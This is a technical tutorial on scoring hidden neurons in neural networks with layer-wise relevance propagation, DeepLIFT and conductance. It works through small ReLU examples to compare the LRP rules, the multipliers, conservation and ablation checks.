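# Attributing a network's output to hidden neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

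## What it means to give a hidden neuron a share of the output

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and puts the sum through a nonlinear function. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

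$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)$$

A hidden neuron, or unit, is any single number the network computes between input and output. The value of neuron $j$ is its activation, $h_j$. In a convolutional image network, the same filter runs over every position of the picture, and the units that share a filter make up a channel. For its output, a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

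Attribution methods divide one output on one input, such as the "sports car" logit for a particular photograph, into shares. Most were first designed to divide it among pixels or words, but several also give shares to hidden units. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) proposed DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Both methods pass the output backward through the network by fixed local rules, scoring every hidden layer on the way to the input. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) proposed the main alternative, conductance, which adds up gradients along a path of inputs.

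Hidden units are worth scoring because the same unit can matter for many inputs. A car's roof can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a channel that responds to roofs can matter in two pictures even when the important pixels are different. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, found such a channel in the image classifier VGG16. It had the most influence on the network's preference for "sports car" over "convertible", and in most of the pictures it picked out the top of the car. When they switched off units in order of importance, a ranking averaged over a whole class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. For pixels, the averaged ranking did much worse than the separate ones.

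### Two easy scores that mislead

Activation is the simplest score for a unit, but it can't show whether a ReLU unit raises or lowers the output, because a ReLU's activation is never negative. Suppose a logit equals $5h_1 - h_2$, with $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$, so the logit is 3. Ranking the units by activation puts $h_2$ first, even though $h_2$ lowers the logit by 2.

This causes problems in real networks too. Leino and colleagues kept only a subset of the 4,096 units in one VGG16 layer and tested how well the network could then recognise a single class. For "chainsaw", the full network recognised 14% of the images, compared with 71% when the subset was chosen by a gradient-based influence score and 21% when it was chosen by activation. When they kept only about 1% of the units, the activation-based subsets recognised no images of the class in any case they tried.

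Multiplying the activation by the gradient (the derivative of the output with respect to the unit) corrects the sign. In the toy example it gives $5$ and $-2$, which are exactly right because everything above the hidden layer is linear. If there is another nonlinearity above the unit, the score can be badly wrong. Suppose the output is $\max(h - 1, 0)$ and $h = 1.1$. The output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation gives the unit a score of 1.1, eleven times the actual output. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same fault with a bias of $-10$, where the score jumps from 0 to just over 10 as the activation passes 10, though the output barely changes. Saturation causes the opposite error, because the gradient is zero at the actual input and the unit therefore scores zero, even though it affected the output on the way to that input.

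### Conservation

A score that hands out 1.1 when there is only 0.1 to share is failing at bookkeeping. The usual remedy is to require that the scores in a layer add up to the thing they explain. For LRP that thing is the output itself, so if $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $F(x)$ the output on input $x$, then in every layer

$$\sum_j R_j = F(x).$$

DeepLIFT and conductance instead explain how the output changes between the input $x$ and a reference input $x'$, such as a black image or a text with all its word vectors set to zero. Their scores in each layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which equals LRP's total, $F(x)$, when the output on the reference is zero. We call the property that each layer's scores add up to a fixed total conservation. Many papers call it completeness, but that word means something else in research on circuits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and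 Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, compares the three versions and concludes that the methods differ in how they distribute the total.

Many different sets of scores can satisfy conservation, as Bach and colleagues pointed out when they introduced the requirement. They gave a rule for a linear classifier that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the $5h_1 - h_2$ example above, the terms are $5$ and $-2$ and the output is 3, so the rule gives the first unit $3 \times 5/7 \approx 2.14$ and the second $3 \times 2/7 \approx 0.86$. These scores sum to 3, but the second unit gets positive credit even though it worked against the class. A method that violates conservation has a problem, but satisfying conservation is weak evidence that the individual scores mean anything.

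There are two common ways to get conservation. The first is a local method that divides the output's value among the units that feed the output, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the input. If every share is divided in full, the total stays the same from layer to layer. LRP has a family of rules for the division, while DeepLIFT works with changes from the reference and expresses each contribution through a coefficient called a multiplier. The second way uses ordinary gradients but takes them at many points between the reference and the input.

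### From integrated gradients to conductance

The path approach comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Draw a straight line from the reference to the input, $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The integrated gradient of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

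Conservation follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The integrand summed over $i$ is the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change $F(x) - F(x')$. Gradients also depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function get the same input scores even if their parts are wired together differently. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT can give such networks different scores.

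They also made the stronger claim that path methods are the only ones that satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms. This is false as stated. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) traced the claim to a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. That theorem covers only functions that never decrease, and the functions that neural networks compute often decrease. The claim holds if we add the axiom that no score may be negative when the function never decreases on the way from reference to input.

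Integrated gradients score inputs. To reach a hidden unit, Dhamdhere and colleagues split each gradient with the chain rule and kept only the part that flows through that unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The formula sums over inputs $i$ to give the total conductance of unit $j$. Each term in the sum is the part of one input's attribution that passes through the unit. Conductance was hard to compute because the formula needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. The original implementation scaled so poorly that its inventors limited one of their tests to 100 images.

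Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that most of this work cancels. Along the straight line, $x_i - x'_i$ is simply $dx_i/d\alpha$. Move the sum inside the integral and take out the factor that doesn't depend on $i$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

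The bracket is the chain rule for $dh_j/d\alpha$, the speed at which the unit's activation changes as the input moves. Total conductance is therefore a path integral over the hidden layer. Add it up over the whole layer and the integrand becomes $dF/d\alpha$, which gives conservation again. In practice one takes $n$ evenly spaced inputs $x^{(k)} = x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')$ and computes

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\,\Big[h_j\big(x^{(k)}\big) - h_j\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big].$$

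At each step, this calculation needs only the unit's gradient and the latest change in its activation. However, it loses the breakdown by input, which is sometimes useful. Lundstrom and colleagues used that breakdown to score the units in a layer for a patch of pixels around one of two traffic lights in a photograph, then switched off the top-scoring 1%. The classifier stayed confident (0.98 before, nearly 1.00 after), but its input attributions moved to the other light.

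### The path has to bend

The hidden activations generally don't move in a straight line when the inputs do. ReLUs switch on at different points along the path, and a unit's activation can rise and then fall. In the conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) proved that treating the hidden layer as the input and moving its activations in a straight line leads to contradictions with the input scores.

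A special case of their counterexample has hidden units $h_1 = x_1^2$ and $h_2 = x_2$ and output $\sqrt{h_1}\,h_2$, which equals $x_1 x_2$ for positive inputs. Take the input $(1,1)$ and the reference $(0,0)$. By symmetry, integrated gradients give each input one half. Since $h_1$ depends only on $x_1$ and $h_2$ only on $x_2$, each unit should receive its input's half, as it does with conductance. Integrating gradients along a straight line in the hidden layer instead gives $h_1$ one third and $h_2$ two thirds. Both sets of scores sum to 1, so checking conservation would not reveal the disagreement.

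Such approximations are now common in work on language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. One popular variant multiplies the unit's average gradient along the input path by the unit's total change in activation. This matches conductance if the activation changes at a constant rate. Another variant interpolates the hidden activations themselves. Some papers still use conductance itself. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) computes it for each layer and word position with Captum, a standard software library, and *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) uses the path-integral form for neurons in models that rank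 search results.

An older relative drops the activation's movement altogether. Leino and colleagues defined a unit's internal influence as the average gradient of the output with respect to the unit, taken over whatever distribution of inputs $P$ one cares about:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x)\,P(x)\,dx .$$

If $P$ is uniform on the line from reference to input, internal influence is the conductance integral without the factor $dh_j/d\alpha$, and omitting that factor can flip the sign. Suppose a linear hidden unit computes $h = -x$ and the output is $h$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 takes the output from 0 to $-1$. Conductance is $-1$, while internal influence is $+1$. The value $+1$ correctly measures how sensitive the output is to the unit, but it is wrong as the unit's share of the change in output on this input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same sign problem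 in a working sentiment classifier.

### Ablation as an outside check

Each of these scores comes from a formula, which can satisfy its own axioms and still misdescribe the network. The usual external test is ablation, which means setting a unit to a fixed value, rerunning the network and measuring how much the output changes. The choice of value varies. Dhamdhere and colleagues set channels to zero, Shrikumar and colleagues in their 2018 paper reset units to their reference activations, and Arora and colleagues mostly use the unit's mean over a dataset. Zero is the simplest choice, but it may put the network in a state that no real input produces.

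Dhamdhere and colleagues removed one channel at a time from an image classifier and a review-sentiment classifier, and correlated each score with the resulting drop in output.

| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

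Gradient times activation does best on this test, despite the good reasons given earlier to distrust it. Rival researchers offered a fair explanation, which is that the test favours this score by construction. Zeroing a single unit is a small step, and gradient times activation is the first-order estimate of that step's effect on the output. On a different test, in which a simple classifier had to tell image classes apart using only five selected channels, conductance averaged 69% accuracy and gradient times activation 57%.

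More fundamentally, the effects of single ablations need not sum to the effect of removing the units together. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output is 1 whenever two signals sum to 1 or more. With both signals at 1, removing either changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output to 0, so the single effects sum to 0 while the joint effect is 1. Conductance would give each signal one half. For a product $h_1 h_2$ with both units at 1, the single effects sum to 2, twice the joint effect, because removing either unit reduces the output from 1 to 0.

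Both answers are correct, because they measure different things. Ablating one unit measures how the output changes when only that unit is removed, while a conserved score divides a total among units that acted together. The two must agree when an entire layer is reset to its reference activations, since the output then becomes $F(x')$. For anything less than the whole layer, whether they agree has to be tested.

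### What each method costs

LRP and DeepLIFT score every unit in the network with a single backward pass. Conductance needs one backward pass per integration step. Ablation needs a separate forward pass for each unit, which means 5,484 passes per photograph to score every channel in the image classifier above.

The number of steps conductance needs depends on the network. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 on a translation model. If the scores don't add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, as conservation requires, more steps are needed.

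In the 2018 comparison by Shrikumar and colleagues on a small classifier of handwritten digits, conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, while DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds. They acknowledged that poor batching caused some of the gap. On large models, even ten passes take a lot of compute. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes integration as too computationally demanding for scoring every neuron in models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, and instead uses a first-order gradient estimate of the effect of zeroing each neuron.

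## A small ReLU network scored by each LRP rule

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, two hidden ReLU units and no biases:

$$a_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) = 3,\qquad a_2 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1,\qquad F = 2a_1 - 2a_2 = 4.$$

The network is small enough to score by hand. One of its units, $a_2$, lowers the output, and the LRP rules differ mostly in how they treat such units.

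LRP starts with the output, here 4, and divides it layer by layer among the units according to what each contributed. A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the units above it, and stopping at any layer gives scores for the neurons in that layer.

Bach and colleagues left the exact split open. The simplest split, which later papers call LRP-0, is proportional. Write $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for what lower unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$, and $z_j$ for the sum of those contributions plus the bias, which is the number that goes into the ReLU. Then

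$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

In the example, $a_1$ contributes 6 to the output and $a_2$ contributes $-2$, for a total of 4. The output's relevance is also 4, so $a_1$ gets $6/4$ of it, which is 6, and $a_2$ gets $-2/4$ of it, which is $-2$.

One layer down, $a_1$'s relevance of 6 splits in the ratio 1 to 2, giving 2 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$. The contributions to $a_2$ are 2 and $-1$, which sum to 1, so its relevance of $-2$ becomes $-4$ for $x_1$ and $+2$ for $x_2$. The score for $x_2$ is positive here because $x_2$ lowers $a_2$, which in turn lowers the output. In total, $x_1$ scores $-2$ and $x_2$ scores 6.

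### Four other ways to split

The weak point of LRP-0 is the division by $z_j$. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 100 and $-99$, LRP-0 gives the units below it 100 and $-99$. The epsilon rule pads the denominator to prevent this:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the output's denominator rises from 4 to 5 and the hidden units score 4.8 and $-1.6$. These sum to 3.2, so 0.8 is lost. A larger share is lost where the denominator is smaller, so on the next step down, three quarters of $a_1$'s relevance gets through but only half of $a_2$'s. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* says the rule is meant to absorb relevance where the contributions to a unit are weak or contradict each other, which leaves a sparser and less noisy explanation. The choice of $\varepsilon$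 varies widely. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses $10^{-16}$, only to avoid dividing by zero, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1.

The gamma rule instead boosts positive weights. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j .$$

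Setting $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive contribution from 6 to 12 and leaves the negative one at $-2$. The denominator is then 10, and the scores are 4.8 and $-0.8$.

The alpha-beta rule separates the two kinds of contribution completely. Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the positive and negative parts of a contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j ,\qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\quad \beta \ge 0 .$$

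With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the positive contributions receive a total relevance of twice the output and the negative contributions receive minus the output, so $a_1$ scores 8 and $a_2$ scores $-4$. The sign convention for $\beta$ varies between papers, so it is easy to copy the wrong setting. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, as do some later papers. The coefficients in their worked example, both one half, would give each hidden unit here a score of 2, even though $a_2$ lowers the output.

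Finally, the z-plus rule is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j .$$

It discards negative contributions, so $a_1$ gets all 4 units of relevance and $a_2$ gets none. $a_1$'s relevance then splits 1 to 2 between the inputs, giving $4/3$ and $8/3$.

### Comparing the scores with ablation

Running each rule down to the inputs, and setting one unit at a time to zero for comparison, gives:

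| Method | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Sum | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 4 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 | −2.67 | 14.67 | 12 |
| Z-plus | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Drop in output under ablation | 6 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Four of the five rules conserve relevance at the hidden layer but give four different answers, so conservation alone can't determine which rule to use. Bach and colleagues suggested also requiring that a larger contribution never receive less relevance than a smaller one, but this constraint covers only positive contributions, so it doesn't apply to $a_2$. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about conservation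 with two deliberately silly rules that both conserve relevance. One spreads the output evenly over all the pixels, and the other gives all of it to the first pixel. Applied to the hidden layer here, the second rule gives $(4, 0)$, the same answer as the z-plus rule.

Ablation gives a way to choose between the rules, at least at the hidden layer. Removing $a_1$ takes the output from 4 to $-2$, a drop of 6, and removing $a_2$ raises it from 4 to 6. These changes match the LRP-0 scores of 6 and $-2$, as they must, because the output is a linear function of the hidden units. For someone studying neurons, the z-plus score is the most misleading, because it gives $a_2$ a score of zero even though removing $a_2$ raises the output by 50%.

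None of the rules matches ablation at the inputs. When $x_1$ goes to zero, $a_1$ falls from 3 to 2 and $a_2$ switches off, and the two effects cancel, leaving the output unchanged. LRP-0 scores $x_1$ at $-2$ based on the slope at the actual input, but that slope changes at $x_1 = 0.5$, where $a_2$ switches off. The epsilon and gamma rules score $x_1$ closer to zero, but I wouldn't give that much weight, since both understate $x_2$ by more than 40%.

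The alpha-beta rule fails in its row of the table because unit $a_1$ has no negative contributions, which makes the beta term zero divided by zero. If the software counts that as zero, nothing is subtracted, so $a_1$ passes on 16 instead of 8 and the inputs receive three times the output. An implementation needs a special case for such units. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* reports a similar problem in practice, where the rule was unstable for any nonzero beta when inputs or weights contained many zeros, which is common with categorical data.

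### Why LRP-0 is gradient times activation

The LRP-0 scores equal the gradient times the activation. The gradient of the output with respect to $(a_1, a_2)$ is $(2, -2)$, and multiplying it elementwise by the activations $(3, 1)$ gives $(6, -2)$. At the inputs, the gradient is $(-2, 3)$, and multiplying it by the input values $(1, 2)$ gives $(-2, 6)$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that this equality holds in every ReLU network.

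The argument is short. Let $c_j = R_j / a_j$ be the relevance per unit of activation. An active ReLU has $a_j = z_j$, so the denominator in LRP-0 cancels against the activation:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\,c_j a_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j ,$$

with the sum running over active units. This is the chain rule for the gradient, and both recursions start from 1 at the output. An inactive unit has an activation of zero, so it gets no relevance, and no gradient passes through it either. The two methods are therefore the same calculation. Sarpong and Commey give the equivalence for networks without biases, but the proof only needs the bias to be in the denominator.

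So LRP-0 has all the faults of gradient times activation. In the earlier example with output $\max(h - 1, 0)$ and $h = 1.1$, LRP-0 also assigns the unit a relevance of 1.1 when the output is 0.1. The equivalence also means that ordinary automatic differentiation can compute LRP-0 without special backward rules or division by small numbers.

In this network the scores also equal conductance if the reference is zero. Because the network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number, so no ReLU changes between on and off along the straight line from zero to the input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and integrating it gives the gradient times the whole change in activation. LRP-0 has the zero reference built in, whereas a user of conductance has to choose it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones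 and colleagues, 2026) sorts attribution methods by this difference and puts LRP and gradient times input in the group whose reference is built into the method.

### What a bias absorbs

Adding a bias of 1 to $a_1$ raises its activation to 4 and the output to 6. LRP-0 scores the hidden units at 8 and $-2$, which still sum to the output. It then divides the 8 in proportion to the contributions to $a_1$, which are 1 from $x_1$, 2 from $x_2$ and 1 from the bias. The inputs receive 2 and 4, as before, and the bias receives the remaining 2. The input scores are therefore still $-2$ and 6, which sum to 4 although the output is 6.

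Bach and colleagues give the general formula. Of a unit's relevance, the fraction that reaches the units below is

$$1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j},$$

which is three quarters for $a_1$. A negative bias makes the fraction larger than 1. In the $\max(h-1,0)$ example the fraction is 11, and the bias holds a relevance of $-1$ that balances the books. The layer of units on its own doesn't conserve anything there.

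One remedy, used in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), is to divide the bias and the epsilon term equally among the inputs' contributions. The contributions to $a_1$ become 1.5 and 2.5, and the final input scores become $-1$ and 7, which again sum to 6. This restores conservation, but an input with a value of zero can now receive relevance simply because it is connected to the unit.

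A bias also makes LRP-0 and conductance give different scores. The altered network outputs 2 on the zero reference, so conductance distributes only the change of 4 among the hidden units. It assigns them 6 and $-2$, while LRP-0 assigns 8 to $a_1$, which includes the 2 that $a_1$ already contributes on the zero reference.

### The deep Taylor argument

Montavon and colleagues conceded that the choice among LRP's rules had been mainly heuristic, and tried to derive the rules from Taylor expansions. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a nearby point plus, for each input, the slope times the distance from that point. If the point is a root, where the function is zero, the terms for the individual inputs account for the whole value. A good root for an image would be the same picture with the object removed. Such roots are hard to find for an entire network but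 easy to find for a single neuron, so deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately.

In the original network without biases, the output $2a_1 - 2a_2$ is zero wherever $a_1 = a_2$. Any point $(r, r)$ is therefore a root, and expanding around it gives the scores $2(3 - r)$ and $-2(1 - r)$. The rules amount to different choices of $r$:

| Rule | Root | Scores for ($a_1$, $a_2$) |
|---|---|---|
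| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (6, −2) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | (4.8, −0.8) |
| Z-plus | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Nearest root | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | (−1, −1) | (8, −4) |

The epsilon rule also expands around a point, $(0.6, 0.2)$, which isn't quite a root. The output there is 0.8, exactly the amount of relevance the rule lost.

Samek and colleagues use this picture to defend the newer rules. The root for LRP-0 is far from the actual activations, so irrelevant differences enter the explanation, while the gamma and z-plus roots are closer. This defence doesn't apply to the last row, because ReLU activations can't be negative. Samek and colleagues agree that the alpha-beta rule has a deep Taylor derivation only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

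Closeness is a doubtful guide to choosing a root, because the closest root gives $a_2$ a score of $+2$, which has the wrong sign. This was less of a worry for Montavon and colleagues because they wanted scores that are never negative, and they acknowledged that this requires a model with no contradictory evidence. Here $a_2$ is contradictory evidence. Every pair of scores that sums to 4 corresponds to some value of $r$, so choosing a root amounts to choosing the scores.

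Sixt and Landgraf (2022) raised deeper objections in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, which investigates why some of these rules give nearly the same explanation for a network after its last layer is randomized. Below the top layer, deep Taylor has to assume that a unit's relevance is its activation times a constant. This can go wrong in the small network. Under z-plus, $a_1$ holds all the relevance, so $R_1$ equals the output, $2a_1 - 2a_2$. The method treats this as $\tfrac{4}{3}a_1$ and gives $x_1$ a score of $+4/3$. But $R_1$ also depends on $a_2$, and around this input it equals $-2x_1 + 3x_2$. Expanding that expression about zero gives the LRP-0 scores, $-2$ and 6, so assuming a constant flipped the sign of $x_1$'s score.

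Sixt and Landgraf proved that the problem is general. If the roots don't move when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, which is close to the method it was supposed to improve on. If the roots do move, their movement affects the scores. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

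They also checked whether the roots lie in the same linear region as the input, as the expansion requires. In a random network with three layers of ten units, only 39% of the roots for the gamma rule had the same gradient as the input, and 14% produced the same output as the input, which left no difference in output to explain. An untrained toy network can't show how often this happens in practice, but it is enough to show that the derivation doesn't guarantee valid roots. I think the derivation is best read as a source of ideas for rules, since it gives little reason to trust the scores.

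### Different rules at different depths

The other rules are useful in practice for deep image networks. LRP-0 heatmaps are noisy there because they depend on the gradient, which changes erratically from one input to the next. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions such as the last few layers. They use epsilon in the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutional ones, and gamma or alpha-beta further down, where it is hard to separate the positive or negative effect of a single pixel from that of its neighbours. The first layer needs another rule because pixel values may be negative. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls this mixture a composite rule. The histopathology study mentioned above uses a typical one, with epsilon in its final fully connected layer and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers.

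The recipe doesn't suit every network. For language models, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the epsilon rule works well and associates gamma and alpha-beta with convolutional vision layers. For a network that answers questions about pictures, Samek and colleagues used z-plus throughout the image-processing part because it had outperformed a mixture of rules in earlier tests. Z-plus also has no parameters to tune.

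Everything else needs tuning. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies this as the main drawback of the modified rules, since the settings or the mixture have to change with the dataset. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to do the tuning. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four rules on one fixed model, so any difference in the scores must come from the rule. Sixt and Landgraf object that there is no principled way to choose, and quote advice from LRP's developers to ask the human user which kind of explanation is easiest to understand.

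That advice is a poor guide for scoring neurons, though it may be reasonable for a heatmap. A hidden unit's relevance depends on every rule applied between it and the output. With the usual mixture of rules, a unit near the output gets roughly gradient times activation, while a unit in an early convolutional layer gets a score that has passed through several steps favouring positive contributions. The early unit is therefore much less likely to get a negative score, whatever it does, so a single ranking of units from different layers partly reflects which rules were applied.

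## A saturated ReLU unit: DeepLIFT multipliers and conductance compared

LRP-0 gives every inactive unit a score of zero, even when switching the unit off is what changed the output. A network with two inputs and one hidden ReLU unit shows the problem:

$$a = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2),\qquad F = 1 - a .$$

At the reference $(0,0)$, the unit's activation $a$ is 1 and the output is 0. At the input $(1,1)$, the unit is off ($a = 0$) and the output is 1. The inputs affect the output only through $a$, so $a$ should get all the credit for the rise. Gradient times activation gives $a$ a score of $-1 \times 0 = 0$. LRP-0 also gives it 0 and assigns the whole output to the bias of 1 in the last layer. The inputs score zero as well.

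This is the network from the first section in which removing either signal alone changes nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues used it to motivate DeepLIFT. They had made a similar point a year earlier in *Not Just A Black Box*, where two inputs of $-1$ switch off a unit whose reference activation is 2, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Both input gradients are zero, but DeepLIFT divides the fall of 0.4 between the inputs, one third to one and two thirds to the other.

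An active unit can also get a score of zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a unit that computes $y = 2x$ and feeds a second unit that levels off at 1 (their formula has a maximum where it should have a minimum). At $x = 1$ the first unit's activation is 2, but the gradient of the output with respect to that activation is zero, so activation times gradient is again zero. Conductance gives the first unit a score of 1, because the output rose from 0 to 1 before it levelled off.

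### Multipliers and their chain rule

DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with a slope measured over the whole distance from the reference. The user chooses a reference input $x'$, and a forward pass on $x'$ gives every hidden unit its reference activation. Write $\Delta h = h(x) - h(x')$ for a unit's change, and $C_{h \to t}$ for the part of a target's change $\Delta t$ that DeepLIFT assigns to the unit. The multiplier is the ratio of the two:

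$$m_{h \to t} = \frac{C_{h \to t}}{\Delta h}.$$

Multipliers follow a chain rule like that of derivatives. If the units $j$ lie between $h$ and the target, then

$$m_{h \to t} = \sum_j m_{h \to j}\, m_{j \to t}.$$

The rule follows from how DeepLIFT passes credit backward. Unit $h$ receives the fraction $C_{h \to j}/\Delta j$ of the credit given to each unit $j$ it feeds, and dividing the total by $\Delta h$ gives the formula. Applying the rule backward from the output gives every unit a multiplier, and a hidden unit's score is its multiplier times its change.

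The remaining task is to find the multiplier for each single step. For a weighted sum, the Linear rule uses the weight itself. The bias is the same on the input and the reference, so it cancels and never receives credit. For a nonlinear function $y = f(z)$ with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule uses the average slope between the reference and the input:

$$m_{z \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'} .$$

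If $z$ is very close to $z'$, the ordinary derivative takes the place of the ratio to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

In the saturated network, the multiplier from $a$ to the output is the weight, $-1$, and $a$ also changes by $-1$, so its score is 1. The sum that enters the ReLU falls from 1 to $-1$ while the activation falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is $\tfrac12$. Each network input's multiplier is then $(-1) \times \tfrac12 \times (-1) = \tfrac12$, and its score is also $\tfrac12$.

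Conductance also gives $a$ a contribution of 1, because the gradient of the output with respect to $a$ is $-1$ all along the path and $a$ changes by $-1$ in total. Ablation gives the same value only if it resets $a$ to its reference activation, which takes the output from 1 to 0. Setting $a$ to zero doesn't change the output, because $a$ is already zero.

Rescale also fixes the opposite error, where gradient times activation gave a score of 1.1 to a unit feeding an output of $\max(h-1, 0)$. With a zero reference, the unit changes by 1.1 and the output by 0.1, so the multiplier is $1/11$ and the score is 0.1.

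*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with each nonlinearity's derivative replaced by its average slope. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, LRP's epsilon rule replaces the derivative with $f(z)/z$ instead. The two ratios are equal when the reference is zero, the network has no biases and $f(0) = 0$. A sigmoid violates the last condition because it equals 0.5 at zero, so $f(z)/z$ grows without bound as $z$ approaches zero. In the paper's tests on sigmoid networks, the epsilon rule concentrated its scores on a few pixels and gave no meaningful explanation. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because it subtracts the reference value before dividing.

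Shrikumar and colleagues compute contributions to the input of the final sigmoid or softmax, rather than to its output, because saturation at the output can distort the scores. Suppose a sigmoid output depends on $x_1 + x_2$ and the reference is zero, where the output is 0.5. With $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first input scores 0.5. If $x_2$ also rises to 100, each input scores 0.25, although $x_1$ adds as much to the sum as before. For a softmax, they also subtract a unit's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

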